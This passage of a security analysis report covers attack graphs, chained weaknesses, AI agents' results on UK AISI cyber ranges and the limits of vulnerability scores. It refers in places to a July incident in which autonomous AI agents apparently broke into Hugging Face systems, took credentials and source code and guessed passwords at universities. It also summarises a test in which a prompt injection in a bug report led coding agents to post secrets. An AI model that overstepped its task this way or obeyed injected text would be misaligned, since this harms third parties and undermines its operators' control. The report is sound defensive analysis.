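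2. A flaw in the database machine's file-transfer service lets the intruder make that machine accept logins from the other one without a password.
3. The intruder logs in to the database machine.
4. A flaw in a program on the database machine turns the intruder's ordinary rights into administrator rights.

Any employee might log in this way, but Sheyner's team counts the login as an attack step because it has conditions and results like the other steps.

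Repairing the flaw in the remote-login service would not stop the intruder, even though that flaw looks the worst because it gives an outsider administrator rights at once. The intruder could still take the other three steps from outside the firewall, though the login would then set off the alarm. Removing any one of those three steps would stop every attack. A choke point is a step that many attack paths share, so removing it cuts them all.

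The software took about five seconds on this example, which has only 101 reachable states. With two more machines and four more kinds of step, it took two hours and produced a graph of 5,948 states and 68,364 transitions. It was far from able to handle a company with thousands of machines.

### An attacker who never loses ground

In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, also published in 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik made the problem much smaller by assuming that no step an attacker takes ever undoes the conditions for another step. Under this assumption, which they call monotonicity, the attacker never has to backtrack.

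Under monotonicity, the order of steps no longer matters. Sheyner's larger example has 229 yes-or-no facts, which allow up to 2^229 states, but the analyst only needs to work out which of the 229 facts can become true. The method starts with the facts that are true at the outset, adds the results of every step whose conditions hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. The analyst then works backwards from the goal to identify the steps that contribute to it. The work grows as a fixed power of the number of facts and steps, instead of exponentially.

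The assumption isn't strictly true. Some attack steps use up a resource that another step needs, and some malware patches the vulnerability it used to get in. Ammann and his colleagues argue that a clever attacker can usually work around such conflicts. In over a year of encoding attack steps from courses for professional testers, their laboratory had found no case that clearly broke the assumption. But they acknowledge that they don't model the attacker being caught.

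That omission matters because an intruder can lose a foothold at any time, as the July agents did at Hugging Face. The signing key stolen from OpenAI, by contrast, still worked days later. Monotonicity therefore describes credentials and knowledge better than footholds, and it fits a group that stores its findings better than it fits a lone intruder. A graph that relies on it shows a defender everything an attacker could reach if nobody responded.

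*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) uses the same assumption to analyse whole networks quickly. Its program contains 24 rules about general types of attack step. One rule lets an attacker run programs on a machine if the attacker can connect to a service there that has a remotely exploitable flaw. The same rule covers any newly reported flaw that fits this pattern. Another rule covers ordinary file sharing, because administrators told the researchers that it had contributed to many intrusions. The program analysed 2,000 simulated machines in about 16 seconds. It can also add hypothetical flaws, which lets a defender plan for zero-days. Checking what would follow from any two undiscovered flaws, on 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software, took about four and a half minutes.

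On a real network with 700 users, the program found four flaws on the shared workstations, but only one gave an outsider a path to users' files. The administrators repaired that one. They could leave the other three, which needed a reboot to fix, because only someone already logged in could exploit them and the administrators trusted everyone with a login. That reasoning fails if an intruder gets one user's password, because the intruder could then exploit any of the three.

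MulVAL's rules also left out flaws that only leak information, which mattered in the July attack. The rules covered flaws that give an attacker more rights or stop a service from working, which made up 84 per cent of the flaws in the team's list for one version of Linux. The first dataset flaw at Hugging Face leaked files. Because an attack graph contains only the kinds of step its rules describe, a graph built from the 2005 rules would have had no link at the point where the agents got their first production credentials.

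### Four kinds of join

Two weaknesses join into an attack path when exploiting one creates a condition needed to exploit the other. Classifying these joins by what the first weakness provides for exploiting the second is useful because a defender would need different evidence for each type.

In a flaw-to-flaw join, one flaw puts the attacker in a position to exploit another. On the accounting firm's reception computer, the flaw in the remote-access program let the intruder reach the flaw that made them an administrator. A vulnerability scanner, a program that checks machines for known flaws, might well report both, but someone would still have to notice that the first makes it possible to exploit the second.

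In a flaw-to-credential join, a flaw exposes a credential, as the dataset flaw at Hugging Face exposed production credentials. Repairing the flaw doesn't undo the join, because the attacker can use the credential until the company revokes it.

In a credential-to-permission join, a system accepts a credential and gives its holder access to something the attacker wants, which may be another credential. This can work without any software flaw for a scanner to report. When people log in to a computer, it stores proof of their identity so that they don't have to keep typing a password. An attacker who controls the computer can use that proof on every other machine where those people have administrator rights, then collect the identities stored there and repeat the process. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack.

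Researchers measured the danger in one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. Their graph had about 198,000 machines and 4.5 million links, each a login, a group membership or a grant of administrator rights. From 981 of 1,000 machines picked at random among those with recent logins, an attacker could have gone on to control more than 1,000 others. The researchers attribute this to an "aggregation of locally reasonable decisions" to grant extra privileges, which nobody had the tools to see as a whole.

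Their program, Heat-ray, searches the graph for a small number of links whose removal would split it into separate pieces. After ten rounds of its suggestions, only 41 of 1,000 machines could still start such a large attack. Simple rules applied to each item alone left more of these machines. Taking administrator rights away from the groups that had the most members and controlled the most machines left about 500, limiting each powerful account to one machine left about 780, and using both rules together left about 240. Heat-ray had the advantage of making more suggestions, 9,000 against 6,000 for the two rules together, but the difference in results is still large.

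This is the best quantitative support for OpenAI's premise that organisations miss attack paths when they assess weaknesses separately. It comes from a single organisation, and it measures what an attacker could have reached, not what happened in an actual attack. The main result also assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. When the researchers instead assumed that every stored identity vanished as soon as it was issued, an attacker starting from a typical machine could still reach more than 700 others within a day.

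In 2009 Dunagan and his co-authors knew of no identity snowball attack inside a large company, but real ones have happened since. SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for finding attack paths, describes an extortion group, Storm-0501, that stole one credential after another until it controlled a victim's network, then crossed into its cloud systems through the accounts that synchronize the two. SpecterOps argues that products for managing access rights could not have prevented the spread, because they track the rights a company grants on purpose and miss what attackers do with stolen credentials. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion agrees with the 2007 data.

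Trust between organisations is the remaining way that weaknesses join. One organisation accepts a login, a piece of software or a connection because it comes from another. In Mandiant's test of a code assistant, for example, the company trusted GitHub as a destination, which included the testers' own repository there. In July the agents crossed several boundaries between organisations that trusted each other in this way.

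This join is the hardest to map because no single organisation has all the facts. Before July, Hugging Face could have mapped its own systems perfectly without including a stranger's container at Modal, and OpenAI could have done the same without including Hugging Face.

### An invented network with two paths

A hypothetical company sells booking software to hotels. Hotels upload documents to its website, and a file converter turns them into a standard format. The converter has a flaw that makes it return other files from the machine it runs on. One of those files contains a service token, a credential that programs use to identify themselves to each other.

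Somebody pasted the same token into a setup guide on the booking company's internal wiki to save colleagues time. A contractor can read the wiki by logging in with her account at her own employer, whose login system the booking company accepts.

The token gives access to the build cache, which stores files from earlier builds of the software to speed up later ones. The converter needs only one folder in the cache, but the token gives access to all of them. Another folder contains an old deployment key, a credential for releasing new versions. The company stopped using the key two years ago but never cancelled it. Its permissions include full access to the customer database, since new versions sometimes change how the database is organised.

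| Step | Needs | Gives | Kind of join | Severity score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the converter | A connection to the website | Service token | Flaw to credential | Yes |
| Log in as the contractor | Control of her account at her employer | Access to the wiki | Trust between organisations | No |
| Read the setup guide | Access to the wiki | Service token | Credential to permission | No |
| Open the build cache | Service token | Old deployment key | Credential to permission | No |
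| Use the key | Old deployment key | Customer database | Credential to permission | No |

Only the converter flaw has a severity score, a standard rating of how serious a software flaw is. The other entries are settings and habits, which these scores don't cover.

An analyst can find the paths by Ammann's method. An attacker who has only an internet connection gets the token in the first round, the old key in the second and the database in the third. An attacker who controls the contractor's account needs one round more. That gives two complete paths:

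1. Converter flaw, service token, build cache, old deployment key, customer database.
2. Contractor's login, setup guide, service token, build cache, old deployment key, customer database.

If the company repairs the converter, a vulnerability scan will come back clean, but the contractor path will remain. Changing the token may not help much. If the new token goes on the same machine and somebody updates the guide, both paths will lead to it. Cancelling the old key would cut both paths without disrupting anyone. Limiting the token to the one folder the converter needs would also cut both. The best order for these fixes depends partly on how likely each step is to succeed, which the graph doesn't show.

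The company would find the contractor path only if somebody had added the wiki to the graph. A computer can calculate paths in seconds, but collecting the facts is slow. Heat-ray relied on three data-collection systems that had taken several person-years to build. They recorded only logins and administrator rights, so they would not have recorded a password in a setup guide.

### Two approvals that leaked secrets

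Weaknesses can also combine within a single automated process. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a 2026 test by Elad Meged of Novee Security on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents can read and respond to incoming bug reports without a person checking each step. The software around the model, called the harness, controls which of the model's commands run and what happens to the output.

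Meged hid a prompt injection in a tidy-looking bug report. The agent extracted some commands from the report, and the harness approved them because they looked safe. By default, the agent then posted the output on the public discussion thread. In Anthropic's case, the output included secrets. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged said. The harness had approved the commands on the assumption that their output would stay private, then published that output without allowing for secrets in it.

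In the model of conditions and results, the approved command's result was text that contained a secret, and the only condition for publishing was that there was some text to publish. An auditor could reasonably have passed either rule on its own. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to follow the output from approval to where it ends up, as Meged recommends. He also recommends that the harness check again whenever a later stage uses something that an earlier stage approved.

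Anthropic fixed each problem he reported and paid him for it, but he kept finding other ways through the same weak point. He thinks paying for one bug at a time encourages a company to treat the problem as solved when the underlying weakness remains.

In OpenAI's tool, one stage of a job could write files that the next stage trusted, so this weakness also came from combining two reasonable decisions. Google's tool failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. This is an ordinary flaw, which Google's advisory rated 10.0, the highest possible severity, so it does little to support the argument about separate assessment. The account of all three tests comes from Meged, whose company sells automated security testing. However, he tested the vendors' own repositories with default or recommended settings rather than setting up a badly configured target.

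### Straight lines and branching searches

OpenAI's premise that a sophisticated attack need not go in a straight line contains two claims. The first is that attacks branch, with several routes to the same goal and many that lead nowhere. The second is that attackers now have the resources to explore those branches.

Security researchers have known for more than two decades that attacks can take more than one route. In 1998, Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* used graphs to find which of an attacker's possible routes had the highest chance of success or took the least effort.

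A finished attack path usually looks like a line, because each step needs the result of an earlier one. The nine links from OpenAI's package server to Hugging Face's source code can be listed in order. But David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, wrote in a column for SC Media that most of the actions Hugging Face recorded did not advance the attack. He gives no count, though the agents' failed attempt to read a cluster's secrets fits his description. The agent was, in effect, drawing an attack graph from the inside. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that it had been mapping out what it could do.

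Autonomous agents change how long this search takes. Suppose an attack path has four steps, and at each step the intruder sees ten plausible moves, one of which is right. If a wrong move fails immediately, the intruder needs at most 40 tries. If wrong moves look fine until the end, the intruder may have to test 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, combinations. The table assumes that each try takes a person an hour and an agent a minute. All these figures are invented.

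| Who searches | Wrong moves fail at once | Wrong moves show only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 hours | 10,000 hours, or five working years |
| One agent | 40 minutes | About a week |
| 100 agents that divide up the combinations | A few minutes | Under two hours |

A graph with obvious dead ends never gave much protection, because a person can manage the search. Dead ends that are hard to recognise protected systems well, but cheap agents remove most of that protection. The table understates what skilled people can do, however. An experienced intruder might see at a glance that only two of the ten moves at each step are worth trying, which leaves 16 combinations. Agents can make up for poor judgement by trying many more combinations, but only if each try is cheap.

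Mytton makes the same distinction when he writes that an agent can spend the effort to find out which paths are dead ends. He notes that Hugging Face said a capable human could have found the same flaws. His column is commentary, and his company sells security software, but the argument doesn't depend on his authority. Dunagan et al. warned in 2009 that administrators must defend every path in the graph and can't assume that any of them is hard to discover.

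The premise about straight lines adds little to a threat model, because part of it has always been true of all attacks and the rest repeats the premise about attackers' attention. A team that already assumes an attacker has time to try everything will need to change little in its map of the network.

Defenders may still have to change how they respond to an attack. The security company Rapid7 observes that many detection and response procedures are still based on the assumption that there will be time between reconnaissance, exploitation and lateral movement. Agents that work on several branches at once can be at different stages in different places. On the night of 11 July, some agents were still breaking into new workers while others already had administrator rights on a machine that hosted a worker. The kill chain model's premise that blocking any phase stops the intrusion also holds only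 when the intruder has a single route. When a group has several routes, blocking a phase closes one branch, and the defenders have to find out whether another is still open.

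## How far AI agents get along a full attack path in tests

An attack graph can show that a route through a network exists, but not whether an AI agent would complete it. An agent may complete each step in isolation and still fail partway through the full route. Researchers test this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for people or agents to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, has published a series of results from its own ranges, the latest on 1 December 2026.

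### From single puzzles to whole networks

Earlier tests mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into one system to retrieve a hidden flag. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran such a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams in April 2025. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans. On the last challenges, which took several steps, the humans did far better. The figures come from the company, which was launching a product for training people and agents together. The agents ran on models from early 2025 or before.

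Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark built around attack trees, describes the same weakness. A model often does well at writing code or analysing a network, then fails when it has to put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan or recover from its own errors. Single-step puzzles don't reveal these failures. AISI moved to ranges because, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, capture-the-flag tests were unrealistic and too simple, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

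### A network with a planted path

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database.

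AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the builders arranged the vulnerabilities in a chain that starts after the intruder has gained access to the network, so a complete path exists. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

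Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 that AISI had reported in April.

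Ten attempts per version are too few for fine comparisons. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same chance of finishing The Last Ones, a gap at least as wide as 3 completions against 6 would still appear about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before.

The strongest models that anyone can download don't get as far. The better of the two that AISI tested, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A full attempt cost about $46, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 but made less progress.

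### Steps completed and attacks finished

Average steps and full completions can give different impressions of the same model. Mythos Preview's three successful attempts in April account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. The other seven must have averaged about 18, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore came from the three attempts that completed the full attack path.

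A simple calculation shows how a small gain at each step can produce this. Suppose an agent passes each step with probability q and stops at its first failure. Its chance of finishing k steps is q^k, and the average number of steps it completes is q + q² + … + q^k. For a path of 32 steps:

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
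| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95 to 98 per cent adds eight steps to the average number completed but nearly triples the chance of finishing the whole path. An analyst who counted only completed paths would see very few for a long time and then a sudden jump.

Because real steps differ in difficulty, an agent can also have a higher average step count than another but a lower completion rate. An agent that got to step 31 every time but no further would average 31 steps and never finish, while one that finished seven runs in ten and completed no steps in the other three would average only 22.

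The right measure depends on where the valuable assets are. If the only one is the database at the end, completions are the right measure. But an intruder who stops at step 22 may already have copied valuable passwords and files. The July agents never found the scorer, but Hugging Face still lost source code and credentials. A defender can learn more from a test that reports which systems the agent controlled at each stage than from either measure.

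### What a larger budget buys

No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Many tests set much lower limits. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's narrow tasks, which each test a particular skill, only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the newest models could complete 80 per cent of the time from about two hours of expert work to 14 hours. AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, but it used the 2.5 million limit, so the estimate probably understates the pace.

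Larger token budgets bring diminishing returns, however. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a little over five percentage points per doubling, so reaching about 40 per cent would take some 200 million tokens.

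An attacker would care more about the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, and it falls as the budget grows. It then rises again because the extra money goes on attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem the model can't solve. The cost per success is therefore lowest when the agent gives up at the right moment, which most of the July agents did not do.

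An attacker can also spend the same budget on one long attempt or many short ones. The formula for repeated tries, which makes short attempts look attractive, assumes that each has some chance of success. On The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed. Mythos Preview had about a three in ten chance of succeeding in a single attempt of up to 100 million tokens.

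Short attempts could still add up if each began where the last one stopped. In tests that the research organisation RAND describes in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on a different model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND infers that agents may break into a partly repaired system faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's agents did much the same on 19 July with the stolen signing key.

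### A network with no planted path

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows domains (groups of machines and accounts under common control) for the corporate, management and research sides. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software on each machine to detect hostile activity. The builders did not deliberately include an attack path.

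The agents were told only to gain administrative control of the research domain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the totals at 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra, with another cut short by a technical fault, and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

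| Range | Model | Budget or typical use | Finished | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 100 million tokens | 0 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Up to 100 million tokens | 6 of 10 | None |
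| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Median 42.6 hours, $429 | 11 of 11 | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Median 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens, $168 | 12 of 12 | Automated only |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the newer model's time as just over five hours. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, that was its fastest run, which cost about $50. A perfect score from 12 runs is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would achieve one about one time in twenty.

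The result still surprised the people who built the range, because AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

A mistake in a router's settings also helped the agents, letting them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", and plans separate tests from outside and inside the network. The runs are therefore much better evidence of what an agent can do once inside than of how it gets in. A specialist company and a national security agency had both worked on the network, yet it still contained an opening that nobody intended.

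AISI had also switched off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. One of them guards stored login secrets, which an intruder collects along the way, so switching it off may have made the attack easier. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the agents had no internet access and no human to steer them, and AISI thinks that either better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) presents the result as evidence of a rapid advance since April.

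GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is little reassurance, since an agent running on it broke into one of Hugging Face's production workers in July. A model that can't get through a hardened network may still get through a less protected one, especially when other agents have left behind a method it can use.

### What a completion rate says about real targets

An agent on The Last Ones can rely on a path being there, so it always has reason to keep going. A real intruder may spend weeks on a network that has no path it can use. Zero Energy largely avoids this problem, since its builders didn't know of a route either. The problem also matters less for attackers who don't care which target they hit, because they can drop the firms that resist and still make money. At $168 an attempt, an attack on the accounting firm's $2,000 worth of records would break even if about one attempt in twelve succeeded, although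 the attackers would also have to pay for getting in.

The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. On Zero Energy, automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. A typical run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a security team many chances to act if it had noticed the intrusion. A watchful defender could also have noticed the agents guessing passwords at the East Asian universities. An agent penalized for noise would have to give up most such attempts, which would lower its chance of success, but these results don't measure by how much.

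Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Zero Energy had no old, forgotten machines and no real users making mistakes, so it may be more secure than many live networks. It also had no cloud services, which most companies use and where many identity and permission problems occur.

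In a test closer to a live target, AISI had several leading models assess its own staging environment, a test version of its systems with the same detection and defences as the live ones. AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing. This shows that the skills transfer to real software, but finding a flaw falls far short of completing an attack while defenders are watching for it.

The tests also ran with the models' safeguards off, whereas ordinary customers of a commercial model would face refusals and monitoring. Criminals who download a model and run it themselves don't face that obstacle, and refusals rarely hindered AISI when it tested such models. Extrapolating from downloadable models' lag of four to six months, Haigh expects models with abilities like Astra's to become available for download during 2027. AISI cautions that the recent lag may not predict whether downloadable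 models will match the latest jumps in ability.

Completion rates don't show what else an agent does during a run. After an exercise of 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, AISI published an incident report on the agents' conduct.

### Which premises the tests bear on

The range tests give the clearest support for the premise that a sophisticated operation doesn't need continuous human direction. On Zero Energy, agents worked for 15 hours or more without help and did original research. People chose the target, set the objective and provided the connection, so human involvement was similar to that in the attack on the universities, where an operator mostly just named the targets.

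The Last Ones provides almost no evidence about whether attacks go in a straight line, because its builders laid out the steps in order. Zero Energy is a better test, since the agents had to search for a route and could run into dead ends. Its results also bear on the premise that organisations can miss attack paths when they assess weaknesses separately, because the agents found a way through a design that careful reviewers had approved. But that route depended partly on a plain mistake and partly on techniques the agents devised themselves. A path made only of weaknesses that look harmless one by one, like the booking company's, would test the premise more directly.

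The tests give the least support to the premise about attention and coordination. An agent's time is cheap, at a few hundred dollars of computing compared with 20 expert hours, and AISI could run the same attack a dozen times without tiring anyone. But each run on these ranges was independent of the others. The July message board and RAND's observation suggest that agents gain from each other's findings, but none of the range results measures how much. Measuring it would require two groups of the same size attacking the same network, only one of them with a shared store of findings, while a staffed security team tries to stop both.

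## What severity scores say and leave out

Few organisations can fix every weakness they find, so they have to choose which to fix first. For software flaws, security teams usually base that choice on published ratings. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, says the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been the default for over a decade. Teams now also use a forecast of which flaws attackers will exploit, a US government list of flaws attackers have already exploited, and a decision tree for when to patch. These ratings mostly depend on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public register that gives each known software flaw a unique CVE ID.

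### CVSS: how bad one flaw could be

CVSS gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. The software's maker usually publishes the base score, which combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much damage an exploit would do. The difficulty depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what rights they need beforehand, and whether a user has to do something first. The damage is measured by the harm to the system's secrecy, accuracy and availability. Version 4.0, the latest, records damage to other systems separately.

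CVSS scores are based on expert opinion. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups in pairs. It then ranked the groups with the method that chess federations use to rank players. Five committee members marked where "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. The experts therefore judged a 9 to be worse than a 6, but nobody measured the size of the difference.

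FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The calculation assumes a working exploit exists, although only 3 to 5 per cent of CVEs have known exploits, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. FIRST therefore wants organisations to adjust the score for their own network and for what attackers are doing.

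FIRST also advises analysts on vulnerability chaining. Suppose one flaw lets a stranger on the internet run code on a machine with only minor effects, and another lets someone already on the machine take full control of it. The analyst may describe the pair as a single attack, combining the first flaw's easy access with the second's heavy damage. This is sensible, and it is how an intruder would see them. But chaining is not a formal metric, according to FIRST, and analysts must find the flaws that belong together themselves. The method also combines only things that analysts have rated as vulnerabilities, which at the invented booking company would be one step out of five.

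### EPSS: how likely an exploit is

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, its machine-learning model uses about 1,400 signals, including exploit databases and reports from security companies. A flaw's score can change daily.

In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security, whose staff helped create EPSS, announced a fifth version of the model for 15 June 2026, covering more than 318,000 CVEs. On the company's own test of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The new version is clearly better, but it still ranks some flaws wrongly.

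Scores can also move without any change in what attackers do. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a record of one flaw's EPSS history, shows the score rising from 0.04 to 0.71 per cent on 15 June. The date suggests that the new model caused the rise. A team with a cut-off of 0.5 per cent would have ignored the flaw before that day but would then have scheduled it for patching.

### CISA's catalogue and the decision tree

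The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE ID, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. A 2025 copy of the catalogue had 1,360 entries, less than half a per cent of the CVEs that EPSS now scores.

CISA created the catalogue in November 2021 through a directive that ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. The agency explained that severity scores had missed how attackers combine flaws. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, some of the most damaging attacks had included "multiple vulnerabilities rated 'high', 'medium', or even 'low'", with attackers using lower-rated flaws to get a foothold and others to gain more rights. The example in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) is weaker support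 for this claim, because its four Microsoft Exchange flaws were all rated "high". The catalogue is better evidence that attackers use flaws with low scores. jericho.blog's *CISA's BOD 22-01* (2021) found scores from 1.2 to 10.0 on the first list, and Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, calculated in September 2023 that a fifth of the entries scored below 5.99. Both sets of scores used an older version of CVSS.

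CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, "supersedes and revokes" that directive, ExecutiveGov reports. CISA was still adding to the catalogue in July.

The new directive sets deadlines according to whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether success brings partial or total control. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, notes that the deadlines rest on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Unlike CVSS and EPSS, which produce a number, SSVC is a decision tree that produces an instruction. The general version that CISA published for any organisation leads to one of four decisions, the mildest of which is to track the flaw.

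VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists new patching deadlines of 3, 14 and 60 days, with the least urgent flaws left until the next planned upgrade. Agencies must comply by 7 December 2026. For the most dangerous combinations, they must also check whether anyone broke in before the patch. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

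CISA's four questions all concern one flaw on one machine. The agency's 2021 remark about combined flaws remains true, but the questions don't cover what an attacker could reach next.

### Weaknesses without a number

EPSS, CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and CISA's published SSVC assessments all rely on CVE IDs. An exposed password normally has no CVE ID, because the IDs cover flaws in products and the password is specific to one company. Overly broad permissions and excessive trust between services normally have none either. An analyst could assign any of these a CVSS-style score, but no feed supplies one.

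At the accounting firm, assuming that both software flaws are already public, the ratings would cover half of the path:

| Weakness | CVSS and EPSS | Effect of CISA's four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the remote-access program | Both | Moved up, because anyone on the internet can reach it |
| Flaw that gives administrator rights | Both | Moved down, because the machine's login screen is not public |
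| Backup password in a settings file | Neither | None |
| Backup account that can change every folder | Neither | None |

If the firm followed the ratings and patched the remote-access program first, it would close this particular path. But an attacker who tricked the receptionist into running a program would still reach the second row, and could then use the password and the permission.

In the July attack, almost certainly none of the nine links in the chain from OpenAI's package server to Hugging Face's source code had a published severity score when the agents used it. Hugging Face would have been open to the same attack even if it had patched every known CVE. Scores would have been of some use to OpenAI on 19 July, when agents in another run exploited a Linux flaw that was already public.

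### Attackers who are already inside

CVSS describes an exploit from a fixed starting point and mostly leaves out what happens afterwards. FIRST tells analysts to stop at an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In its example, a web server discloses the administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. The analyst should count this only as a loss of confidentiality, because the attacker may have nowhere to use the password. If a similar flaw leaks the password to someone already logged in to the machine, the analyst should count it as full control.

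That rule keeps scores consistent between analysts, who can't know every customer's network. It also means that a vendor's score doesn't cover the later steps of an attack path. At Hugging Face, the first dataset flaw disclosed files, and the later steps depended on which credentials those files contained.

However, FIRST rates both password flaws "high", at 8.8 and 8.5. A flaw that gives administrator rights to someone with only an ordinary account on the machine, like the one the intruder used at the accounting firm, would also score 8.5. An auditor who called that flaw harmless would have contradicted the base score.

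The adjustments that FIRST recommends can hide such a flaw further. Its *Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a flaw scored 9.3. Putting the system behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and adding a device that blocks known attacks lowers it to 7.7. With more protections, including a rule that only administrators may use the system, and no reported exploit, the score falls to 0.1. Each reduction is reasonable for an attacker outside the firewall. The first no longer applies once an intruder has taken over a machine behind the firewall, and a stolen administrator's password undoes another, but the recorded score stays at 0.1.

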